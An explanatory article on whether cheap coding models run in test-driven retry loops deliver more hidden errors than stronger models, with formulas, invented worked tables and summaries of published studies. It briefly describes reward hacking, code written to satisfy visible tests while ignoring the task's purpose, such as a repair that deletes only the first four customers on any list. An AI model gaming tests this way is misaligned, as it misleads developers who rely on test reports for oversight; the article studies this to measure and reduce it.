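# Do cheap models that retry until the tests pass hide rare, severe errors that a stronger model avoids?

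## Retry loops, tests and the question about hidden errors

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model edit files and run commands on a computer. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, the model writes code for it, and the agent runs automated tests, which are short programs that call the new code with chosen inputs and check its outputs against the expected ones. In a *retry loop*, the agent has the model try again after each failure until the tests pass or the agent reaches a limit on attempts.

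Retrying until the tests pass turns many failed attempts into finished work, but it may also hide severe errors. Tests check only some of the inputs the code will receive, so wrong code sometimes passes, and a model that often makes mistakes gets several chances per task to make one the tests miss. If the missed mistakes are rare but very damaging, a cheap model in a loop could look as reliable as an expensive one and still do more harm.

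Suppose a company wants a function that takes a list of customer numbers and deletes those customers' records. The developer supplies three tests: a list with one number, a list with four, and a list with a number that belongs to nobody. The model's first attempt deletes only the first customer on the list, so the second test fails. Its next attempt builds a database command with one condition for each number. All three tests pass and the agent reports success, but no test covered an empty list. When no customer has asked for deletion, the list is empty and the command has no conditions, so it deletes every record in the table.

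### The loop as an algorithm

A retry loop takes four inputs: a description of the task, a model, a set of tests and an attempt limit *N*.

1. The model generates a first result from the task description.
2. The agent runs the tests on the result.
3. If every test passes, the agent accepts the result and stops.
4. If the model has already made *N* attempts, the agent stops and reports failure.
5. Otherwise the model generates another result, and the agent returns to step 2.

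Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, studied tools with this structure that write code, write tests or translate code between programming languages. They allowed up to ten repairs after the first generation, which they count as step 0, so *N* is 11. Tool builders more often stop at three or five, mostly without giving evidence for the choice, but in these experiments the first three or four repairs brought most of the gain.

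Hidden errors enter at step 3. Kiecker and colleagues define the loop as running until it produces "a correct solution" or reaches its limit, but an agent can't check correctness directly, only whether the result compiles and passes the tests. They later concede that such checks "may not fully capture semantic correctness".

The tests in step 2 are the *visible tests*. To find out whether an accepted result is right, researchers need *hidden tests*, which play no part in the loop. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 programming tasks with both kinds of test, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). In a database task, the visible tests try the commands for selecting, joining and grouping data one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them in a single query. The hidden tests add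 no requirements beyond those in the specification and the visible tests. By the same rule, an empty list would be a fair hidden test for the deletion function, because the company asked it to delete the customers on the list, and an empty list has none.

Zhao and colleagues worry about agents writing more code than any developer can review, which would leave the visible tests as the only oversight. A developer who read every line might well notice the missing condition in the deletion function, but could not discover it from the test report alone.

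### Three procedures that go by the name of self-correction

People use "self-correction" for several procedures, and they differ in what information reaches the next attempt.

In *resampling*, step 5 starts again from the task description. The agent discards the version that deletes only the first customer and sends the same prompt again, without showing the model the failed code or the test output. The tests therefore affect only which version the agent keeps, not what the model writes. Because the loop stops at the first version that passes, a higher attempt limit doesn't help if that version is wrong.

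In *repair*, the model gets the failed attempt back, usually with the test output ("expected 6 remaining records, found 9"), and changes it. Here the tests also shape the code, because each failed run reveals something about what they check. Tools vary in how much they show the model about the tests. Kiecker and colleagues ran one tool, OpenCodeInterpreter, in two versions. One included the tests in the opening prompt, and the other gave the model information about them only through the output of failed runs.

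In the third procedure, the model rereads and revises its own answer without any outside signal, such as a test result or compiler error. It may catch the empty list this way, but it may also break something that worked, and the procedure has no way to tell which has happened. Kiecker and colleagues separate tools that rely on the model alone from tools that use feedback from running the code, and they cite survey work reporting that the success of self-correction depends strongly on the source of the feedback. Their remaining category contains tools that split the job among several agents. In INTERVENOR, for example, one agent turns compiler errors into a repair plan and another carries it out.

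Only resampling and repair count as retry loops, because only they use a test to accept or reject a solution. Working systems often mix them. Zhao and colleagues wrapped three search methods around coding agents. One of them, AIDE, can draft a new solution, debug a failed one or improve one that already runs. Another, which they call Linear and credit to a 2025 proposal by Huntley, repeatedly refines a single solution.

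### Why people run cheap models this way

The main reason is price. Developers pay for models by the token, a piece of text of about four characters, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model for technical work, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Anthropic's small model costs an eightieth as much, $0.10 and $0.50, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, according to its *Claude Haiku 5.5* page. OpenAI charges the same prices: $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its *Flagship models* list, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna at its published standard rate.

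A worked example in Anthropic's *Pricing* documentation assumes a one-hour coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. At Fable 5.2's rates, the session costs $1.00 ($0.40 for input and $0.60 for output). At Haiku 5.5's rates, it costs 1.25 cents. If each attempt uses that many tokens, a developer could buy eighty attempts by the cheap model for the price of one by the strong model.

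In practice the cost advantage is smaller. Anthropic charges another $0.08 per hour of running time when it hosts the agent, and with that fee the two sessions cost $1.08 and about 9 cents, a ratio of roughly 12 to 1. Repair also makes prompts longer, because they accumulate failed attempts and test output, and Haiku 5.5's rates are five times as high for prompts above 100,000 tokens. Two models may also use different numbers of tokens on the same task. Even so, a cheap model can fail many times before it costs as much as a strong model's single attempt.

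Anthropic recommends such loops for its own coding agent. Its *Best practices* page advises users to supply a test suite or another check that returns a pass or a fail, after which Claude "iterates until the check passes". The page calls such a check "the difference between a session you watch and one you walk away from". Anthropic's training course *Give Claude a feedback loop* suggests targets such as having every test in a named file pass. For bug fixes, it tells developers to start with a test that fails because of the bug and to stop the agent from editing that test.

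Neither page is about cheap models in particular. In July 2026, OpenAI argued in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* that lower prices make "routine implementation" economical to run broadly. It offers the cheaper GPT-5.6 models in Codex, its coding agent. Kiecker and colleagues experimented with loops that ran on low-cost models (Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini).

### Four outcomes and two measures

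A task can end in four ways. The agent may accept a right result, such as a deletion function that works for every list. It may accept a wrong result, as in the example, which is a *false acceptance*. It may reject a wrong result. Or it may reject a right result because a test is faulty or requires something the developer never asked for, such as deletion in a particular order. The agent may have discarded several attempts by the end of a loop, so a rejected task counts here as "right but rejected" if at least one discarded attempt was right, and as "wrong and rejected" if none was.

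Only the false acceptance hides a wrong result from the developer. When the agent rejects its last attempt, the developer gets a failure report and knows the work still needs to be done.

Two measures describe how common false acceptances are:

- *False-acceptance share* = wrong and accepted ÷ all accepted
- *Delivered-error rate* = wrong and accepted ÷ all tasks

The rate equals the share multiplied by the fraction of tasks that the agent accepts. A developer can use the share to judge how far to trust a result that has passed, and an organisation can use the rate to estimate how many wrong results it will receive from a given number of tasks. One agent can do better than another on one measure and worse on the other, as the following invented figures for 100 tasks show.

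| | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | False-acceptance share | Delivered-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, one attempt | 40 | 4 | 1 | 55 | 9.1% | 4% |
| Weaker model, loop | 78 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 13.3% | 12% |
| Stronger model, one attempt | 85 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5.6% | 5% |
| Stronger model, loop | 90 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 7.2% | 7% |

With one attempt each, the weaker model has the higher share and the lower rate. A larger fraction of its accepted results are wrong, but it delivers fewer wrong results overall because so few of its results are accepted. A retry loop removes this accidental protection by getting more of them accepted. In these figures, the weaker model in a loop and the stronger model with one attempt both get 90 of 100 tasks past the visible tests. A developer who looks only at test reports would think them equally good, although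 the weaker model has delivered more than twice as many errors.

Zhao and colleagues use a different measure, the "reward hacking gap", which is the fraction of visible tests that a program passes minus the fraction of hidden tests that it passes. A program that passes every visible test and 95 percent of the hidden ones has a gap of 5 percentage points, but it counts in full towards the false-acceptance share because the agent accepted a wrong result. Reward hacking means satisfying the tests in a way that violates or ignores the purpose of the task, but an honest oversight such as the empty list widens the gap just as much as a trick does.

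### Three claims

The suspicion about cheap loops combines three claims that experiments can test separately.

Claim 1: A weaker model in a retry loop has a higher false-acceptance share than a stronger model.

Claim 2: The weaker model's false acceptances are more severe than the stronger model's.

Claim 3: The stronger model avoids those errors on the same tasks and under the same visible tests.

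"Weaker" and "stronger" refer to how often a model's single attempt is right on the tasks in question, not to its price or general ranking, though the weaker model is usually cheaper. Zhao and colleagues order their models by score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and describe that score as a coarse proxy. In the experiments of Kiecker and colleagues, Gemma-4 did best and GPT-4o-mini worst with most of the tools, but that order did not hold with CASCADE, which its makers had probably tuned to GPT models.

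Claim 1 concerns only the number of false acceptances, so researchers can test it by running hidden tests on everything the agents accept. To test claim 2, someone also has to grade the errors by *severity*, the harm that an error does if someone uses the result, because hidden tests return only a pass or a fail. A deletion function that reports the wrong number of deleted records fails a hidden test, and so does one that empties the customer table. If a weaker model produced twice as many false acceptances as a stronger one, but with the same mixture of trivial and disastrous errors, claim 1 would be true and claim 2 false.

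An error can be rare because few tasks contain it or because few inputs trigger it. The deletion function is wrong from the day the agent accepts it, but it does no damage until the list is empty, which might happen weekly or once in three years. Both measures above count tasks, so they can't be used to tell how often a wrong function receives the input that makes it fail.

Claim 3 does not follow from the other two. If the task description never mentions empty lists, the stronger model may write the same faulty command as the weaker one, and that command will pass the same three tests. The stronger model could deliver errors on a smaller share of a hundred tasks and still fail on this one. A natural way to test the claim is to collect the tasks on which the weaker model delivered an error, run both models on them, and check whether the stronger model does better. The weaker model has to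 be rerun because it would get some of those tasks right by luck the second time, so a comparison with its original failures would favor the stronger model.

Claims 1 and 3 also don't specify how many attempts the stronger model gets, so it needs testing both with one attempt and in a loop. A buyer with a fixed budget may have to choose between a cheap model in a loop and one attempt by an expensive model. But that comparison changes both the model and the number of chances for a wrong solution to pass the tests. In the invented figures, the weaker model in a loop delivers 7 more errors per 100 tasks than the stronger model with one attempt. When the stronger model also runs in a loop, the difference falls to 5. The other 2 errors come from looping and would appear with either model.

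Scores from single attempts can also make a model look far worse than it is in a retry loop. When Kiecker and colleagues had models translate code, Qwen3.5 completed about 30 percent of the tasks on its first attempt and Gemma-4 about 85 percent, but the difference shrank with each repair. Strong models seldom work in single attempts either. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as a model that tests its own work as it goes, so many buyers are choosing between a cheap model in a loop and an expensive model in a loop.

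## How repeated sampling changes the share of accepted results that are wrong

If a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten, twenty independent attempts have an 88 percent chance of including at least one solution. The failed attempts don't matter as long as the tests can identify the solution. In 2024 this calculation led to hopes that small models could match large ones by making enough attempts.

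In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the fraction of problems that at least one attempt solved. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Google's small Gemma-2B model rose from 0.02 percent with one attempt to 7.1 percent with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects on GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. With the same agent software, five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of the issues for $10.80 in total, while single attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51.

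Brown and colleagues found that picking the right attempt can be hard. On mathematical word problems, which come without tests, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But the share answered correctly by the best method of choosing among the attempts rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. For code, they assumed that higher coverage translates directly into better results because tests identify the correct attempts, which is true only if wrong code never passes the tests.

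### The formula for a single task

Suppose that each attempt at a task is right and passes the visible tests with probability *p*, and is wrong but passes them with probability *q*. Otherwise it fails. For the loop to deliver a wrong result on attempt *k*, the first *k* − 1 attempts must fail and the next one must be wrong but pass. The probability of that is (1 − *p* − *q*)^(*k* − 1) × *q*. Adding up these probabilities for every *k* from 1 to the attempt limit *N* gives a geometric series, and its sum is the delivered-error rate for the task:

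delivered-error rate = *q*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*]

The part in square brackets is the probability that any attempt passes at all. The formula for right results is the same except that it has *p* on top of the fraction instead of *q*, so the bracket cancels when one divides wrong results by all accepted ones:

false-acceptance share = *q*/(*p* + *q*)

The share of accepted results that are wrong does not depend on the attempt limit. On a task with *p* = *q* = 0.05, half of the accepted results are wrong whether the loop allows one attempt or a thousand. More attempts only raise the chance that the developer receives a result, right or wrong. With one attempt, the loop delivers a wrong result 5 percent of the time and reports failure 90 percent of the time. With twenty attempts, it delivers a wrong result 44 percent of the time and reports failure 12 percent of the time.

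The derivation assumes that attempts at the same task are independent. That fits resampling but not repair.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same result for a procedure that generates all *N* attempts at once and picks at random among those that pass. This is equivalent to putting the attempts in random order and taking the first that passes. The paper also proves that, compared with tests that never pass wrong code, flawed tests lower the fraction of tasks with a right result by at most *N* times the average *q*. If the average *q* is 1 percent, the loss after three attempts is at most 3 percentage points, so a trial with few attempts can make flawed tests look nearly perfect. With 250 attempts, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and so guarantees nothing.

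False acceptances also make the loop finish sooner. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give the average number of attempts until one passes as 1 divided by the probability that an attempt passes. For the task above, that is ten attempts, compared with twenty if the tests caught every error. When many tasks share one budget, finishing early can increase the number of correct results. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reports simulations of loops that keep retrying maths problems with an unreliable checker. At intermediate budgets, the loops solved more problems when the checker passed some wrong answers, because they made fewer attempts at the hardest problems.

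### Why the share rises over a mixture of tasks

Although the share stays constant on each task, it usually rises over a whole workload, because retries go mostly to hard tasks.

In an invented workload, 80 percent of tasks are easy and 20 percent are hard. Each attempt by a weaker model has probability *p* of producing a correct result that passes the tests and probability *q* of producing a wrong result that passes. On easy tasks, *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.01. On hard tasks, both are 0.05. With one attempt each, 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 74.8 percent of tasks pass the tests. Wrong results that pass make up 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 1.8 percent of all tasks, or 2.4 percent of accepted results. Most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so 71 percent of the tasks that go to a second attempt are hard. After up to twenty attempts per task, 97.6 percent of tasks have been accepted, and 9.9 percent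 of the accepted results are wrong. Hard tasks account for 91 percent of those errors.

A stronger model has *p* = 0.98 and *q* = 0.002 on the easy tasks, and *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.05 on the hard ones.

| Attempt limit | Weaker: accepted | Weaker: false-acceptance share | Weaker: delivered-error rate | Stronger: accepted | Stronger: false-acceptance share | Stronger: delivered-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
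| 1 | 74.8% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 93.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 99.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 93.0% | 7.9% | 7.4% | 100.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 97.6% | 9.9% | 9.7% | 100.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The two models deliver similar numbers of errors when each gets one attempt, but the weaker model delivers more than six times as many as the stronger one when each gets twenty. On hard tasks both models have the same *q*, so a single attempt by either is equally likely to be wrong and pass. The stronger model does better on these tasks because it usually writes a correct solution before it writes a wrong one that passes.

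Results that pass only after retries are therefore more likely to be wrong. In this example, 2.4 percent of the weaker model's results that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 12 percent on the second, 37 percent on the third, and about half from the fourth onwards. A developer who sees only that the tests passed can't tell how many attempts a result took, so it would make sense for agents to report that too.

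If the tests caught every error, the same loop would deliver a right result on 92.8 percent of tasks after twenty attempts, instead of 87.9 percent. So in about half of the cases where the loop accepted a wrong result, it would otherwise have found a right one later, and in the rest it would have reported failure.

Real tasks can divide sharply into easy and hard. In data that Iyengar reanalyzed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted 128 maths problems and succeeded in 27 percent of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 percent of them at least once. The actual figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Using average values of *p* and *q* in the formula for a single task also treats all tasks as equally hard, so it misses the rise in the false-acceptance share altogether.

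### Measurements on HumanEval and MBPP

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether retries could close the gap between weak and strong models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They first circulated the paper as *Inference Scaling fLaws* and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

Their tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises with tests written by people. One exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The original tests served as the visible tests. The hidden tests came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions to which other researchers had added many more test cases. After excluding tasks with broken or inconsistent tests, Stroebl and colleagues had 150 tasks from HumanEval and 321 from MBPP.

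The researchers used at least 200 attempts per model on each HumanEval task and 50 on each MBPP task. Cohere's Command Light made 1,000 attempts at each HumanEval task because on many tasks it produced nothing that passed. The other models ranged from CodeGen and Vicuna 7B to GPT-4o. With this many attempts, the researchers could estimate *p*/(*p* + *q*) for each task. The average over the tasks estimates the fraction that a loop with no attempt limit would get right.

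This ceiling was lower for weaker models and rose almost linearly with single-attempt accuracy across model families. The weaker models therefore had higher false-acceptance shares, which is consistent with claim 1. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile code that happens to pass the tests.

If a stronger model's single-attempt accuracy is above a weaker model's ceiling, the weaker model can't match it with any number of retries. This was true of many of the weaker models when compared with GPT-4o.

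In the invented workload, too, the weaker model can't match the stronger one by retrying. However many attempts it makes, it gets at most 0.8 × 0.9/0.91 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 89.1 percent of tasks right, while the stronger model gets 92.4 percent right with one attempt. Yet the weaker model looks better on the visible tests, because it passes them on 97.6 percent of tasks within twenty attempts, and the stronger model passes them on 93.6 percent with one.

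The ceiling has to be calculated for each task and then averaged across tasks. Only 2.4 percent of the weaker model's first-attempt passes are wrong, but the ceiling of almost 98 percent which that figure suggests is too high. First-attempt passes come overwhelmingly from easy tasks, while an unlimited loop would also deliver a result for every hard task.

The weakest models are hard to measure this way, because *p*/(*p* + *q*) is undefined on a task where nothing passed. Stroebl and colleagues left such tasks out of their main estimates, then repeated the calculation assuming that the missing results were all right or all wrong. Command Light still had no passing solution for a substantial fraction of HumanEval tasks after 1,000 attempts, so its ceiling is much less certain than GPT-4o's.

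### Two error rates that move in opposite directions

Iyengar reanalyzed the same published attempts and found a pattern that seems to contradict this one. On HumanEval, 1.5 percent of Vicuna-7B's wrong attempts passed the original tests, compared with 31 percent of GPT-4o's. More accurate models generally had a larger share of their wrong attempts pass. The rank correlation between accuracy and that share was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP.

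This result has a different denominator from the earlier one, although Iyengar presents it as a replication. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the share of passing attempts that were wrong, while Iyengar calculated the share of wrong attempts that passed. Both papers use the term "false positive rate", which has probably added to the confusion.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose Vicuna gets 10 percent of attempts right and GPT-4o gets 90 percent right (these accuracies are invented). In 1,000 attempts, Vicuna would produce 100 right results and 900 wrong ones, about 14 of which would pass. GPT-4o would produce 900 right results and 100 wrong ones, 31 of which would pass. GPT-4o's mistakes are about twenty times as likely to pass as Vicuna's, but they make up only 3 percent of its passing results, compared with 12 percent for Vicuna. GPT-4o's mistakes probably pass more often because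 a strong model's wrong code tends to be nearly right, whereas a weak model's often fails on almost any input.

This means a test suite's error rate can change when a developer switches models. Tests that caught 98 percent of an old model's mistakes may catch a much smaller share of its successor's. The stronger model still does better in this example, but only because it makes far fewer mistakes.

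Iyengar's figures for HumanEval and MBPP come from reanalyzing existing attempts, so they are not independent evidence. The CodeContests analysis is a stronger test. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs by three models on the public example tests and then on the full set, and found the same ordering of models.

### How many attempts to allow

If a false acceptance does no more harm than a failure report, the loop may as well continue indefinitely, since every additional result that passes might be right. To study what happens when a false acceptance does more harm, Stroebl and colleagues assigned a reward of 1 to each right result, 0 to each failure report, and 0, -1, -2, -4 or -8 to each wrong result. They then calculated the average reward on HumanEval for every attempt limit up to 200, using 1,000 random orderings of the attempts. They subtracted nothing for the attempts themselves.

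When a false acceptance was counted as four times as bad as a right result was good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. If the penalty for a false acceptance is high enough, it would be better not to use the model at all.

Their explanation is the mixture effect. Most HumanEval tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. The model solved the easy ones within a few attempts, so the later attempts went to hard tasks, where a solution that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong.

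An appendix to the paper models this with two kinds of task. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58 percent of tasks count as easy, and Llama solves them 87 percent of the time. The other 42 percent count as hard, and it solves them 13 percent of the time. The tests accept all correct code and reject 75 percent of wrong code. In the notation used above, the easy tasks have *p* = 0.87 and *q* = 0.13 × 0.25 = 0.0325, and the hard tasks have *p* = 0.13 and *q* = 0.87 × 0.25 = 0.2175. An accepted result on a hard task is therefore wrong 63 percent of the time.

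Each failed attempt makes it more likely that the task is hard. That probability rises from 42 percent before the first attempt to 83 percent after one failure and 97 percent after two. Another attempt is worth making as long as the chance of a right result times its benefit exceeds the chance of a false acceptance times its harm. With these figures, the best limit is three attempts if the harm is 0.7 times the benefit, two if they are equal, and one if the harm is twice the benefit. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the best limit is zero for Llama 3.1 8B and for almost all the other models for which Stroebl and colleagues ran the calculation.

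Under the same rule, the weaker model in the invented workload should get two attempts if the penalty for accepting a wrong result is 4, and one if it is 8. The stronger model should keep trying at either penalty, because even on hard tasks its attempts are fourteen times as likely to be right as to be wrong and pass. The best number of retries therefore depends on the model, even with the same tasks and tests.

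The measured differences between model families were large too. For Llama 3.1 70B, the proportion of false acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama and Command models it rose much more gradually, so at low costs the best limit on attempts was far higher. Stroebl and colleagues looked for an intuitive reason and found none. A limit that works well for one cheap model may be wrong for another, so it seems necessary to measure it for each model.

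The cost ratios are assumptions. The experiment penalized every false acceptance equally, whether the code mishandled a rare input or returned nonsense, so it cannot show whether weaker models make worse errors. Stroebl and colleagues suggest only that the ratio could be far above 1 in security-sensitive software, where a bug may let an attacker in.

### What the accepted errors looked like

Stroebl and colleagues read ten randomly chosen false acceptances, five from each set of exercises. Most were logical errors or failures on unusual inputs. In the exercise about positive numbers, CodeGen-6B had written a function that also converted every number to an integer. It passed because the original tests contained only integers, but it would turn 0.5 into 0. In another exercise, a Code Llama solution handled nested parentheses correctly but failed on empty input, the same kind of gap that made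 the deletion function dangerous. A few solutions gave the right output but were too slow on large inputs.

Some of these cases are debatable. In one exercise, a CodeT5+ solution raised an error when given an empty list, while the extended tests expected it to return an empty list. The instructions are unclear about which behavior is right. Stroebl and colleagues expected such ambiguities to affect weak and strong models about equally but did not check. If they are wrong, part of the difference between models comes from how well each guesses what the test writers intended.

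They also tested readability in separate runs with 50 attempts per HumanEval task, telling the models to follow a naming convention (camelCase or snake_case), to keep lines and functions short, or to comment every line. For every model and every instruction, wrong solutions that passed the tests followed the instruction less often than correct solutions did. Perhaps a model that misreads one part of a prompt is more likely to misread another part in the same attempt. A broken style rule is a weak sign that accepted code is wrong, but a developer can check for it without writing more tests.

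### The influence of poor tests

The exercises in HumanEval and MBPP each require a single function, far less than people now ask of coding agents, and the strongest model in the comparison, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Stroebl and colleagues also didn't check whether the models had seen the benchmark tests during training, which could help a model pass them without solving the task properly. The formula also applies to larger programs and newer models, but their values of *p* and *q* may be very different.

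The share of accepted results that are wrong depends heavily on the quality of the tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the passing attempts were wrong. Most of the difference between weak and strong models came from these tasks, and when Stroebl and colleagues looked at them alone, the relation between accuracy and false acceptances was steeper. On CodeContests, Iyengar found that no wrong programs passed the public tests on most tasks, but many passed on a few.

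Better tests let fewer wrong solutions pass. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes adding generated tests to a set of programming problems. The average fraction of wrong solutions that passed fell from 8.27 to 2.11 percent, and the number of problems on which it exceeded 5 percent fell from 81 to 27. But on 134 of the 257 problems that received new tests, those tests also rejected some solutions that had counted as correct. Some of these solutions had real mistakes, while others failed because the new tests were too strict.

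False acceptances can be rare when the tests come from programming competitions, because those tests are designed to catch wrong solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) had models fix bugs in programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. Of the 216 fixes that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, 4 (1.85 percent) were wrong. The paper cites an estimate of 6.5 percent for LiveCodeBench itself, from a sample of 101, and suggests that the rate is lower for debugging because it starts from a program that is already nearly right.

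Most software doesn't come with tests of that quality. Stroebl and colleagues note that developers often have no human-written tests for a new task and would have to generate them, possibly with a language model. They left open how such tests would affect the results. Model-written tests might be more thorough than HumanEval's, but they might also reject correct code, and the experiment excluded tasks where that happened.

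### Spending retries on stricter checks

Retries can reduce errors if they come with a stricter check. Dorner and colleagues studied checkers that score each answer, so the user can choose the passing score. Raising this threshold means fewer answers pass and the loop needs more attempts, but the answers that pass are usually more likely to be right. In their analysis, extra attempts improve accuracy only because they make a higher threshold practical. A fixed set of tests has no threshold to raise, so extra attempts only produce more accepted results.

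Iyengar found an example of this in data from a coding agent working on 492 GitHub issues. The checker, a language model, estimated the probability that each fix was correct. With one attempt per issue, accepting only fixes that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the checker rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again. The best policy was no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter filter with four or more.

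Taking a majority vote among judges is another way to tighten a check, but it works only if wrong answers don't fool most of them. Iyengar compared the verdict of one language-model judge with a majority of nine on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. The majority accepted 53.4 percent of wrong answers, slightly more than the single judge's 50.7 percent, and final accuracy barely changed. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judge models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine votes raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 64 attempts per question.

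A short trial doesn't show how accurate such a combination will be with many more attempts. Dorner and colleagues prove that, unless more is known about the checker, the accuracy observed up to any given budget is compatible with an eventual accuracy anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Early results depend on how the checker treats obviously bad answers, and later results depend on whether it gives its very highest scores to right or wrong answers. In their experiments on grade-school maths problems, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was as good a checker as one with 32 billion when the loop made few attempts, and the larger model became better only as the number of attempts grew.

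## What happens when the model repairs its own failed attempt

The formula *q*/(*p* + *q*) for the false-acceptance share doesn't hold for repair, because each failed attempt is in the prompt for the next one. The attempts therefore aren't independent, and the chance of a right solution (*p*) and the chance of a wrong one that passes (*q*) can both change after every failure.

Let *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ be these two chances on attempt *k*, and *s*ₖ the probability that the loop gets as far as attempt *k*. Adding up over all attempts gives

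false-acceptance share = Σ *s*ₖ*q*ₖ ÷ Σ *s*ₖ(*p*ₖ + *q*ₖ)

For a task with *p* = *q* = 0.05 and a limit of three attempts, resampling passes the tests 27 percent of the time, and half of the accepted results are wrong. If repair raises *p* to 0.2 and *q* to 0.1 from the second attempt on, the task passes 56 percent of the time, and 36 percent of the accepted results are wrong. If repair instead raises *p* to 0.1 and *q* to 0.2, the pass rate is the same and the test reports look the same, but 64 percent of the accepted results are wrong.

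The deletion example shows how test output could raise *q*. The first attempt removed only the first customer on the list, and the test failed with the message "expected 6 remaining records, found 9". The right fix is to go through the whole list. But a model could also make the function delete the first four customers on any list, which passes all three visible tests and fails on a list of five. Such a fix does not have to be a deliberate trick, though failed submissions can lead to deliberate tricks too.

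### Early studies and what changed

In 2023, many researchers doubted that models could correct themselves. Huang, Chen et al. (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that without outside feedback, models struggled to improve their answers to reasoning problems and sometimes made them worse. For code, tests can supply that feedback. But Olausson et al. (2024, first circulated in 2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, suspected that models were poor at explaining what was wrong with their own programs. Repair worked substantially better when a stronger model wrote the explanation, and even GPT-4 was much better at repairing its programs with explanations from people.

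Newer models do better, at least where answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside feedback. On logic puzzles where the task is to find values that satisfy a formula, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. It changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1 percent of the puzzles, compared with up to 13 percent of harder reasoning and knowledge questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97 to 100 percent on the puzzles, but only from 80.9 to 82.3 percent on a set of open-ended reasoning problems. The experiments didn't include writing code.

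Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, also have trouble with outside corrections. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) reports that they often ignored correct solutions they were given. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most of the models it covers left errors in their own output but corrected the same errors in text from someone else. This is a problem for repair because the failed program in the prompt is usually the model's own.

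### Retrying with and without the failed program

Any kind of retry raises the chance of success, so repair looks good when compared with a single attempt. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) compared it with resampling instead. Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters each tried the 378 tasks in MBPP+ once, then got up to eight retries on the tasks they had failed. Verma varied only the contents of the retry prompt.

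| Added to the task on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

After eight retries, repair with test output had raised the share of tasks solved by the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 12.2 percentage points over the single attempt, while resampling had raised it by 18.3. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the differences between the conditions were too small to distinguish from chance. Real test output did not do measurably better than the bare notice at any model size.

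Verma's explanation is anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to edit it slightly or copy it. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33 to 68 percent of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14 percent with resampling. Asking for a diagnosis first reduced the copying somewhat, but at 7 billion parameters it used 2.5 times as many output tokens as resampling for a gain of 0.8 points, which could be chance.

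A longer prompt alone doesn't explain the result. Verma also added solved examples from other tasks to the prompt and found no measurable effect.

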